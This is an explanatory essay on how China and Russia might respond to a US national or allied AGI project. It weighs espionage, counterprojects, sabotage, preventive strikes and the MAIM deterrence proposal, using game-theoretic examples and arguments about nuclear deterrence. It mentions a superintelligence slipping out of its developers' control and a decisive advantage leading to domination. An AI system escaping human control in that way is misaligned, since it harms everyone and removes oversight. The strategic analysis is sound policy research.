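# How Excluded Great Powers Might Respond to a National or Consortium AGI Project

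## What a central AGI project is for, and how an excluded power could respond

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. In the United States, competing private companies do most of the work towards it. Some officials and researchers have proposed replacing this competition with a single central project. One government or a group of governments would run or direct it, and it would do most of the frontier AI development in their bloc. Supporters hope this would reduce racing and leave more time for safety. China, and to a lesser degree Russia, would be excluded powers, with no share in the project's control, knowledge or guaranteed benefits, and they could respond in ways that defeat these aims. No government has yet run such a project against a rival, so the evidence about how excluded powers would respond is indirect and comes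 from strategic theory, the nuclear age, war games and what these countries are doing now.

Much of the worry is about what might follow AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing once AI does most AI research. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, includes something similar in his definition of AGI, which requires that a system also be able to improve itself without human help.

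A country that got through an intelligence explosion first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: military and cyber force that no other state could resist, defences good enough to stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. Whether AGI would provide any of these is disputed. James Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that AGI would let anyone safely invade a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks a rival's behaviour will depend more on what its leaders believe AGI can do than on what it can actually do.

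The debate involves two measures of time. Lead time is how many months the leader is ahead of its nearest rival, and it is the most time the leader can spend on safety without falling behind. Calendar time is how long the world has before anyone builds AGI or superintelligence. A crash programme can increase lead time while reducing calendar time. Nobody knows how much calendar time there is. In 2025 Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, while Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, forecast that AI would handle most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027.

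### What centralization would buy

The case for a central project is that it would mean fewer racers, a longer lead and better security. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine these expected gains in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which compares a single Western project with several. They call it a rough research note, and it contains no data, but it is useful because it separates effects that advocates tend to treat as one.

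The simplest benefit of a central project is that it reduces racing. Competing companies have a reason to move fast and neglect safety, and merging them removes the competition between them. Hadshar and Davidson expect centralising to reduce racing, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products where customers can tell the difference.

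The longer lead comes from pooling computing power. If one developer had all the West's AI chips, it should progress faster and pull further ahead of China. With that lead, it could stop when stopping is most valuable, between human-level AI and superintelligence. Speeding up now could therefore reduce racing later, which Hadshar and Davidson admit is somewhat paradoxical.

The trouble is that the length of the lead depends on both runners. Some invented figures show how:

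| Situation | Leader could finish | Rival could finish | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several Western projects | month 36 | month 48 | 12 months |
| One project, rival does not react | month 30 | month 48 | 18 months |
| One project, rival speeds up | month 30 | month 40 | 10 months |

If the rival does not react, the merged project gains six months for safety work. If the rival brings its own AGI date forward by eight months, the leader has less time for safety than it had before the merger. The time left before anyone has AGI also shrinks, because somebody will have it by month 40 however cautious the leader is.

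Hadshar and Davidson list several ways the gain could be lost. China might centralize in response, and might do so faster and more efficiently. It might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might slow a single American project, as might the loss of new ideas that competing firms would have had. Even without a Chinese response, selling the project to the public as a way to beat China might make it politically harder for a president to pause at the crucial moment, despite a comfortable lead.

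Better security would protect the lead from theft. A thief would mainly want a model's weights, the learned numbers that make an AI system work. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the system without paying to train it, so a theft can erase a twelve-month lead in a day. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might come earlier, before the defences were ready. Some of the exposure would grow with the project's size, since each extra employee or building gives attackers another way in. The government could also provide or require strong security at several separate companies instead of creating a single project.

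Centralization may protect against some thieves better than others. A single well-guarded project would probably shut out weaker groups, but China has the means to break in, and the merger would give it a stronger motive. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralization is more likely to limit the general spread of dangerous AI than to keep China from getting the weights. This is a serious weakness in a plan meant to secure a lead over China.

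They find the overall effect on racing between the United States and China unclear, but their best guess is that racing would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal. They also think centralization is probably bad on balance, though mainly because it would concentrate power in one project closely tied to one government. They would change their minds if China lacked the chips to compete or the American merger turned out to be surprisingly efficient, since either would let the lead grow. The answer depends mainly on how much China would and could accelerate, which is an empirical question.

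Concentration also matters to outsiders. Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell their best systems widely and cheaply, and a monopoly has less of one. Hadshar and Davidson expect the rest of the world to have worse access to advanced AI under a single project. Exclusion would then hurt a foreign government more than it does today, when a government outside the American industry may still be able to buy its systems.

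### National, allied and shared projects

How threatening an AGI project is to an excluded power depends on who takes part in it. In a national project, one government alone decides what to build and how to use it. In an allied consortium, the United States would share the project with friendly states. China would still be excluded, but Mueller thinks a consortium might reassure Beijing somewhat if Chinese leaders expected the allies to restrain Washington. The allies could do that only if they had a real vote. If they only contributed money, the consortium would look to Beijing much like a better-funded national project.

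A consortium that includes rivals goes further by making the otherwise excluded power a member. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues for something similar, a shared AI programme under verifiable, multilateral oversight. Such a consortium could still leave out some powers, and if it included China but not Russia, it would have to deal with a nuclear-armed excluded power.

The style of the project may matter as well as its membership. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, compare two American precedents, each of which cost about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, or some $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single weapon. The Apollo programme was public and civilian, and its technology had both civilian and military uses. Chessen and Martell want any AGI project to follow Apollo,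 partly because a Manhattan-style effort could start a militarized race with China that the United States might lose. AI now needs vast amounts of electricity and construction, and China is good at supplying both. It planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. Their worry about escalation is reasonable, but a civilian style would only partly address it. Rockets that carry astronauts resemble those that carry warheads, and a rival that expects AGI to be decisive has cause to worry about a civilian project too.

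### What exists in December 2026

The Manhattan comparison entered official discussion in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. As of December 2026, the United States has announced no such project, national or allied, but it has a growing set of looser arrangements with confusing names.

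The largest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It brings 15 federal agencies together with industry, universities and the Energy Department's laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems. By July 2026, agencies had committed over $5 billion to it across 278 research projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is about a twentieth of what one year at the Manhattan or Apollo rate would cost. The mission has no mandate to take over AI development.

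In June 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a few days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument from the left (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Shares would give the government a claim on the companies' profits and perhaps some influence, but would not merge the three competitors into one.

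On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the official term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In American government usage the phrase now covers ordinary AI, so a "Super Intelligence" programme may have nothing to do with systems that outclass humans. The White House presented an accord with the industry on the same day. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

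The Super Intelligence Force, which followed in October, is a coordinating body that leaves the building of AI to companies, though it sounds the most like a central project. Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), tasks the Force with coordinating the federal government's effort to keep America ahead, but not with building AGI. By mid-October the Force had begun work on a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

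A foreign government may find it more alarming. The official website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." Mueller advises a leading country with an insecure rival not to oversell what AGI will do for its military power. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the Force and publicly vowing to win fit poorly with that advice. If beliefs drive reactions, as Mueller holds, foreign governments could begin some of their responses to a central project before it exists.

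### The possible responses

Mueller sorted the options into a typology for RAND. The summary in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* covers a state whose rival seems about to reach AGI first, and also a state that has AGI already and faces challengers. Mueller concentrates on preventive action against the opponent's programme. Milder choices are open as well. In rough order of severity, an excluded power could:

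1. accept the project and follow fast, leaving the Americans to do the pioneering and trying to be better at putting the results to use;
2. bargain for a share of the project's control, knowledge or benefits, or for limits that bind both sides;
3. spy on the project, to copy its weights and learn its methods;
4. launch a counterproject, a state-backed crash programme started or sped up in answer to the other country's;
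5. apply economic pressure, by withholding goods that the project needs or, at the extreme, by cutting off Taiwan's chips;
6. sabotage the project covertly, through cyberattacks, tampering or agents on the inside;
7. attack it openly, for instance with missiles against data centres, chip factories or power stations;
8. maintain a standing threat of attack, to be carried out if the project goes too far, which is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

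Putting the threat last on the list is debatable, since a threat that works destroys nothing and is in that sense milder than a single act of sabotage. It comes last because it would apply to the whole project for as long as the project ran, and the penalty for defying it would be open attack.

A preventive attack uses open force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might fight to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to a rival. If so, the leader could attack too. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, extends the possible targets beyond buildings to the models themselves and the people around them, from researchers to investors, whom an attacker could threaten, corrupt or kill.

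Mueller also distinguishes the acts on the list by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can tell who carried them out. No state could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a corrupted training run might pass for a software fault. A government that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation, though an act small enough to hide may also do less damage. Motive can be just as hard to identify. In a war over Taiwan, either side might strike the other's AI industry simply to weaken its economy or armed forces, and such a strike would be little evidence of how China responds to an AGI project as such.

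Governments can also combine these responses, and some combinations work better than others. Espionage helps a fast follower, and a counterproject gives a country something to trade in negotiations. Fast following conflicts with preventive attack, since a country that plans to rely on American discoveries would hurt itself by destroying the laboratories that produce them.

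## Why a power shift can make attack look rational

Of an excluded power's possible responses, a preventive attack is the hardest to explain. The attacker would suffer heavy losses and invite retaliation, and there is nearly always some deal that would leave both sides better off than a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. If Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville, Weakville can hand over 80 per cent of what they would be fighting for, and both avoid the losses of a war. Since wars still happen, something must stop countries from making such deals.

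### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers two main explanations for why rational governments go to war. One is that governments hide what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without giving away its plans. Governments racing towards AGI would have similar reasons to hide what their systems can do.

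The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so a country that is growing stronger can promise to be moderate later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Its weaker rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now, while it still has a fair chance. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

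In pre-emption, unlike prevention, the danger comes from the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself, though it leaves fewer deals that both sides can trust. An AGI race could involve both dangers. Preventive pressure would build as the leader approached AGI, and a crisis would be more dangerous if surprise cyberattacks worked much better than ones the target expected.

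Robert Powell later narrowed down when commitment problems lead to war. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he identifies the common cause as a large and rapid shift in power. Separately, he argues that a country may fight because it expects one war to be cheaper than keeping up its defences against a rival for ever. An excluded power might reason this way if it expected an endless and expensive effort to protect its nuclear forces from AGI.

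Powell's work also suggests that better information does not always prevent war, contrary to what most models that blame wars on secrecy imply. By 1939 Britain had grown more confident that it understood Hitler's aims, and this made it less willing to give way. Similarly, inspections that showed an American project to be close to superintelligence could alarm China more than rumours would.

### A worked example

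Suppose that each year an excluded power and the country running the central project divide something worth 1, such as influence over Asia. Each values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today, so holding all of it forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As in Fearon's model, the rising state proposes a division each year, the declining state either accepts it or goes to war, and the winner of a war keeps everything from then on.

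Today the excluded power has a 0.4 chance of winning a war. It expects this to fall to 0.1 next year, when its rival will have AGI. If winning is worth 10 and the war would cause it losses of c, then fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − c, or 4 − c. Fighting next year would be worth only 1 − c.

The rival can try to buy peace, but it can offer at most the whole of this year's stake, which is 1. Next year it will need to offer only enough to stop the excluded power from fighting, which is 1 − c, or nothing if c is more than 1. Seen from today, peace is therefore worth at most:

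1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − c)

If c is at least 1, the second part is zero, and attacking is better when 4 − c is more than 1, which means c is below 3. Attacking is also better when c is less than 1, so it is better whenever c is below 3.

The war would still be a waste, because both sides could do better with a deal. If c = 1.5, fighting is worth 2.5 to the excluded power. A deal that gave it 0.3 of the stake every year would be worth 3, and the rival would keep 7, more than the 6 it could expect even from a war that cost it nothing. But after AGI the rival could cut the excluded power's share to zero without provoking a war, so the excluded power has no reason to believe the rival would keep the deal.

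The limit depends on how far and how fast the balance shifts:

| Chance of winning now | Chance next year | Attack pays if the war costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.37 | (never pays) |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 |

The top row shows why Powell stresses speed. If the fall from 0.4 to 0.1 took ten years, the excluded power would lose 0.03 a year, and its rival could compensate it for each year's loss from that year's stake. A sudden fall is too big to compensate this way. The bottom row shows that a stronger power, with more to lose, will accept a costlier war to stop the same rise. But once the expected fall is large, making it larger changes little. The limit would stay at 3 if next year's chance were zero instead of 0.1, because an excluded power facing a war that costly already expects nothing from peace.

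Nuclear weapons deter attack by raising c. Suppose that a limited war costs 1 and a nuclear exchange costs 50, five times the maximum value of the whole stake. If r is the chance that the attack leads to a nuclear exchange, the expected cost is 1 + 50r. This exceeds 3 when r is above 4 per cent, so on these figures even a small risk of escalation is enough to deter. A government tempted to attack would therefore look for methods that seem unlikely to escalate, such as cyberattacks.

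### When preventive attack is likeliest

Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. RAND published a revised version of the paper, and Clark (2025) quotes its four main variables in *Import AI 430*.

The first is the expected shift in power, including its size, speed and duration. In the example, this is the fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Clark notes that the risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind can then hope to catch up. It would have no such hope if AI rapidly improved itself and quickly changed the military balance.

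A strike on an AI project might only delay it, whereas the example assumes that a war settles everything. If the strike destroyed one data centre and left the researchers, the code and the other chips intact, the project could recover within months. The RAND paper recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" for this reason. A central project may do the opposite, since a government that wants to guard its secrets closely has reason to keep them in few places.

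The third variable is the downside of attacking, chiefly retaliation and escalation. Mueller warns in Kreps and colleagues that if the downside is small enough, a government may try an attack even when it has almost no chance of success. Strong defences may therefore deter missile strikes much better than hacking. They also have to cover every weak point, since an attacker can choose any that remains.

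Finally, an excluded power has more reason to attack if it expects conflict anyway, whether that means war or excessive demands that a stronger rival might make without one. Britain would fall as far behind an American AGI project as China would, but it has much less reason to fear that the United States would use its lead to coerce it, and so less reason to see the shift in power as a threat.

In the RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash conclude that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. But they rate the probability of war as low in absolute terms. According to a passage that Clark quotes, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought that the shift would be irreversible, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies set on destroying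 them, and that force could prevent it without starting a general war. Doubt about any one of these would weaken the case for attacking.

The LessWrong post also applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, but concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. It and RAND disagree about the values of the theory's variables, such as how large the power shift would be and how well an attack would work. Nobody can yet measure these, so RAND's low estimate is a judgement about politics, not based on frequency data.

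RAND's other main finding is that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent someone else from getting one. The worked example suggests why. Suppose the leader has AGI and a 0.9 chance of winning a war, and expects this chance to fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up. The same calculation gives a limit of 8 instead of 3, because the leader would be giving up a much stronger position. The United States might therefore be tempted to attack a Chinese counterproject that was about to succeed. This adds to the dangers of a central project and gives China a reason to fear the project before anyone has threatened China.

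### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for an American race to superintelligence rests on two assumptions that count against racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and know what is at stake. The paper does not defend either assumption, but examines what follows if both are true.

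If both are true, Chinese and Russian leaders will reason the same way as American ones. An American project would threaten to cancel their nuclear deterrent, and with it their main protection against the United States. The belief that makes racing attractive in Washington therefore makes it rational for Beijing or Moscow to stop the race by force. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives a shorter version of the argument, describing China's choice as one between permanent subordination and military action.

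They accept that all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as an American superintelligence. But they think leaders might gamble on something smaller, such as cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even a few tactical nuclear weapons. Since both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, the attacker might expect the United States to hold back.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a country can race without a serious risk of war only in three situations:

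- Its rivals have not understood what superintelligence means. But then they are not racing either, and the country has lost its own reason to race.
- It can hide how far it has got. This is unlikely, because rivals can watch its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals think they can win. That requires a very close race, in which the leader has no spare months to spend on safety.

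Good security against espionage may protect the American lead but also increase the danger of attack. If China cannot steal from the project, it has one fewer peaceful way to keep up, and force becomes more tempting.

This argument has a gap because it relies on a limited strike, which would have to do enough damage to remove the American lead yet look too minor to deserve a severe response. Those aims conflict, especially if Washington also believes that superintelligence will decide the future. A president who believed this would treat losing the project as a disaster and might retaliate accordingly. By the logic of the trap, a larger expected prize strengthens the motive for attack, but it probably also increases the expected retaliation.

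China would also struggle to time an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very sudden jump in capability would be decisive, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. But a sudden jump gives little warning, so China would have to attack on uncertain evidence, perhaps years too early, or wait and risk being too late. The main question about MAIM is whether rivals could manage this problem with a standing threat of sabotage.

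Katzke and Futerman think the danger of war makes cooperation possible. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth more than 10, each country would do better to race regardless of what the other did.

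The result therefore depends on the value of winning alone. Katzke and Futerman put this value low because the winner might have to fight a war, lose control of its system, or lose its democracy to the few people in charge of that system. They also give an example in which restraint fails. A US government sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, it will go ahead.

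Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a harsher result in a single-round US–China game, where each side's best choice is to sabotage the other. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and AI systems that do not do what people intend.

### Nuclear deterrence after AGI

The power shift makes attack look rational only if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that it probably could not. To escape retaliation, a country with AGI would need to either destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving.

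A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads, and hit them at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse it all under real conditions. Better computing would not remove this uncertainty, because the defender could keep changing what the attacker needs to know. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. One of Fearon's colleagues pointed out that Russia could even put missile submarines in Lake Baikal.

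A perfect defence looks no easier. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and an enemy can send many decoys with them. The enemy can also avoid missiles by smuggling in bombs or using underwater drones. Fearon thinks that only something like mass mind control would let a country with AGI rule out all these attacks.

He offers North Korea as evidence that nuclear weapons can make up for other weaknesses. Its population is 2 per cent the size of China's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. He writes that a serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a wrestling match, with each side bidding by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The winner may be the side that cares more about the outcome. A country fighting for its survival can accept a very high risk, even against a richer opponent with AGI.

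Fearon's argument weakens the case for attack in two ways. China's ability to protect its vital interests would fall by much less than the worked example's drop from 0.4 to 0.1, so it would have less to prevent. The cost of war would also stay high. This second problem remains even if Fearon is wrong about superintelligence, because a preventive attack has to come before the rival's AGI is ready, when everyone's nuclear weapons still work. China would be risking nuclear retaliation now to avoid losing its own deterrent later.

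This is a strong objection to the claim that excluded powers would have to attack, but it has limits. Fearon is mainly concerned with conquest. He allows that AGI could help a country seize less than vital territory, or help China disable American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. He also expects governments to respond if their deterrent weakens at all by building more weapons and changing how they control them, which could be dangerous. And in a severe crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike first, even if neither could succeed.

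### The fear of domination

Whether attack looks rational depends mostly on what an excluded power thinks the winner would do. The worst case, which Patell and Guest (2026) call "trampling" in *Demonstrating Restraint*, is that the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will make this possible, but foreign governments might fear it anyway and accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

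The worked example can include this fear. So far the worst result of peace has been getting nothing, but suppose domination is worth −10, whether it follows defeat or a peaceful American victory. If the excluded power attacks today, it has a 0.4 chance of winning the whole stake and a 0.6 chance of being dominated, so attacking is worth 4 − 6 − c, or −2 − c. If it stays at peace and expects certain domination next year, it gets 1 − 9, or −8. Attacking now is therefore the better choice whenever c is below 6, twice the earlier limit. Assuming the same losses from a nuclear exchange as before, the excluded power would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of one, instead of 4 per cent.

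American promises could reduce the fear, but Patell and Guest explain why rivals would find them hard to believe. Breaking a promise normally damages a country's reputation, but a country that dominated the world might not care. A financial penalty that seems serious today might seem trivial after an AI boom. Leaders also change, and even the same leaders might want different things once they had overwhelming power. Gestures of goodwill prove little even when they require real sacrifice, because an aggressive government would gladly make them to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

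Stronger guarantees would limit what the United States could do, and most are hard to arrange. The United States could build AI that refused to help attack other countries, but developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and China would also need to know that no secret data centre was running a different system. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It would give up a good deal of control by doing so, and an aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force. Giving rivals a share in the project is another possible remedy, but it has its own difficulties.

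The fear can arise without a central project. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers linked AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, to American state power, even though a private company had built it. A government-run project would remove any doubt about whose power it served. Some American language adds to the fear. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that democracies could use AI to gain military superiority and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

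Uncertainty makes all this less dangerous. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one for domination. Suppose the rival gives each of these an even chance, so that it sees a one in eight chance of losing everything, and otherwise expects to keep 0.4 of the stake every year. If the worst result of peace is again 0, the rival would be better off attacking only if its losses from the war were less than about 0.4, even if the United States offered no concessions. This is why Patell and Guest think that modest reassurance might be enough. It only has to keep a worried government from attacking, which is much easier than removing all its fears.

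There are good reasons to expect such doubts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American projects closely and competently, but notes that influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would remove the motive for a preventive war.

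Scepticism of this kind is a fragile protection, because it could disappear quickly if AI made a striking advance or a rival announced a crash programme. Leaders who had ignored the subject would then have little time to think. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because officials need to understand what powerful AI might do, but those who are convinced of it are also more likely to consider an attack. Rendall and colleagues add that fears of a disarming strike, even unfounded ones, could make governments quicker to use force in a crisis.

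## Mutual assured AI malfunction and its critics

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project by force may attack years too early or a week too late. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* as a way to make such an attack unnecessary. Each great power would keep the means to wreck the other's most advanced AI projects and make clear that it would use them against any bid for dominance. Neither would make such a bid if both believed the threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

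### From fear to deterrence

The argument begins with two reasons for China to fear an American superintelligence. The United States could use the system to dominate China, or it could lose control of the system, which could then endanger everyone, including China. American promises of good behaviour would address only the first danger, and the commitment problem makes them hard to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that America's own allies would also worry about a loss of control.

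China is close behind the United States in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think even a gap of a few months could come to threaten a country's survival if AI systems did all the research on their successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. This could set off an intelligence explosion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lag would equal five years of research at today's pace.

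Rivals also have the means to interfere. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips has a few fragile links. Protecting all this would take time and money that competing companies would rather spend on getting ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little justification to spy on a rival's AI industry or prepare attacks on it, since that is their job even when tensions are low.

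The attacks would form an escalation ladder, from covert interference with a project to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating step by step gives the other side chances to back down and lets a government show that it is serious without starting with missiles.

All this becomes deterrence only if the leading country foresees it and holds back. According to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that requires China to prefer a risk of war to American domination, and the United States to prefer slower AI development to a war with China. The American preference is easier to imagine if the slowdown binds both countries. In a later review for IAPS, Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably agree to limit its own. If China sabotaged American projects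 while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate.

### A prediction and a piece of advice

In their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will threaten or sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence, whether or not anyone recommends it. They also advise governments to make this standoff more stable, because they consider the alternatives worse. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper was making the prediction or giving the advice. A defender of the paper, replying under their post, agreed that it could have been clearer.

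Much of the advice is about avoiding surprises. Governments should tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond, and should open their data centres to some form of inspection. They should build those data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and should not fortify them so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for AI dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites a precedent for deliberately staying vulnerable, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence.

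The prediction and the advice could each be right without the other. Delaney, who puts the chance that the prediction is right at about one in four, treats the advice as a separate question that depends on values as well as facts. Someone who thinks that nobody will learn to make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept a few missile strikes to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear winter would not. The answer also depends on how strongly one prefers a future that the United States dominates to one that it shares with China.

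### The case against a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues' main argument against an American Manhattan Project for AI is that, if the prediction is right, a crash programme to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Supporters of such a project have to assume that rivals would do nothing while the United States either gained permanent supremacy or lost control of what it had built. They could not count on secrecy either, since the data centres would be hard to hide.

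Hendrycks and Khoja go further and suggest that rivals could treat a bid for total dominance as an act of war. In an early RAND critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr had described threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the description fits the bid for dominance better, and that the threat is self-defence. They admit that few people yet see building AI this way, but they argue that norms can change and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until this norm changes, though, a country that fires first at a civilian data centre will look like the aggressor, perhaps even to its friends.

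The argument applies to an allied consortium almost as strongly as to a national project, since the prize is the same. A consortium that included China would still exclude Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has no other way to compete.

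Whether MAIM counts against centralization itself is less clear. On this account, an attempt at dominance provokes rivals, and a central project that admitted inspectors and kept humans in charge of its research might not look like one. It might even be easier to deter than scattered companies. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power centralized so that each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

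### Stopping a programme and punishing an attack

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. But nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, which strategists call deterrence by punishment, while MAIM relies on a threat to stop a programme before it succeeds, which they call deterrence by denial.

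*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that shows why punishment works so well for nuclear weapons. Let V be the value of disarming an enemy, π the chance that a surprise attack would do it, D the damage from retaliation if it failed, and I the cost of making the attempt. Attacking is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero, so V must be more than:

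(I + (1 − π)D) / π

In the previous section's example, a nuclear exchange was a loss of 50 and the whole stake was worth 10. If the attack itself carries a loss of 1, an attacker with an even chance of success would need a prize worth 52 to break even. For a prize of 10, the attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 85 per cent. Submarines and mobile missiles keep the chance far below that, so both sides can safely wait.

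According to the same paper, a country that loses a race to AGI has no credible way to retaliate once the leader has a working AGI under its control, and if the leader loses control, the loser shares in the ruin. Fearon's argument that nuclear forces would survive AGI is a good reason to doubt that the loser would be unable to retaliate. For anyone who accepts the paper's claim, MAIM is a way for the weaker side to penalize the leader earlier, while it still can.

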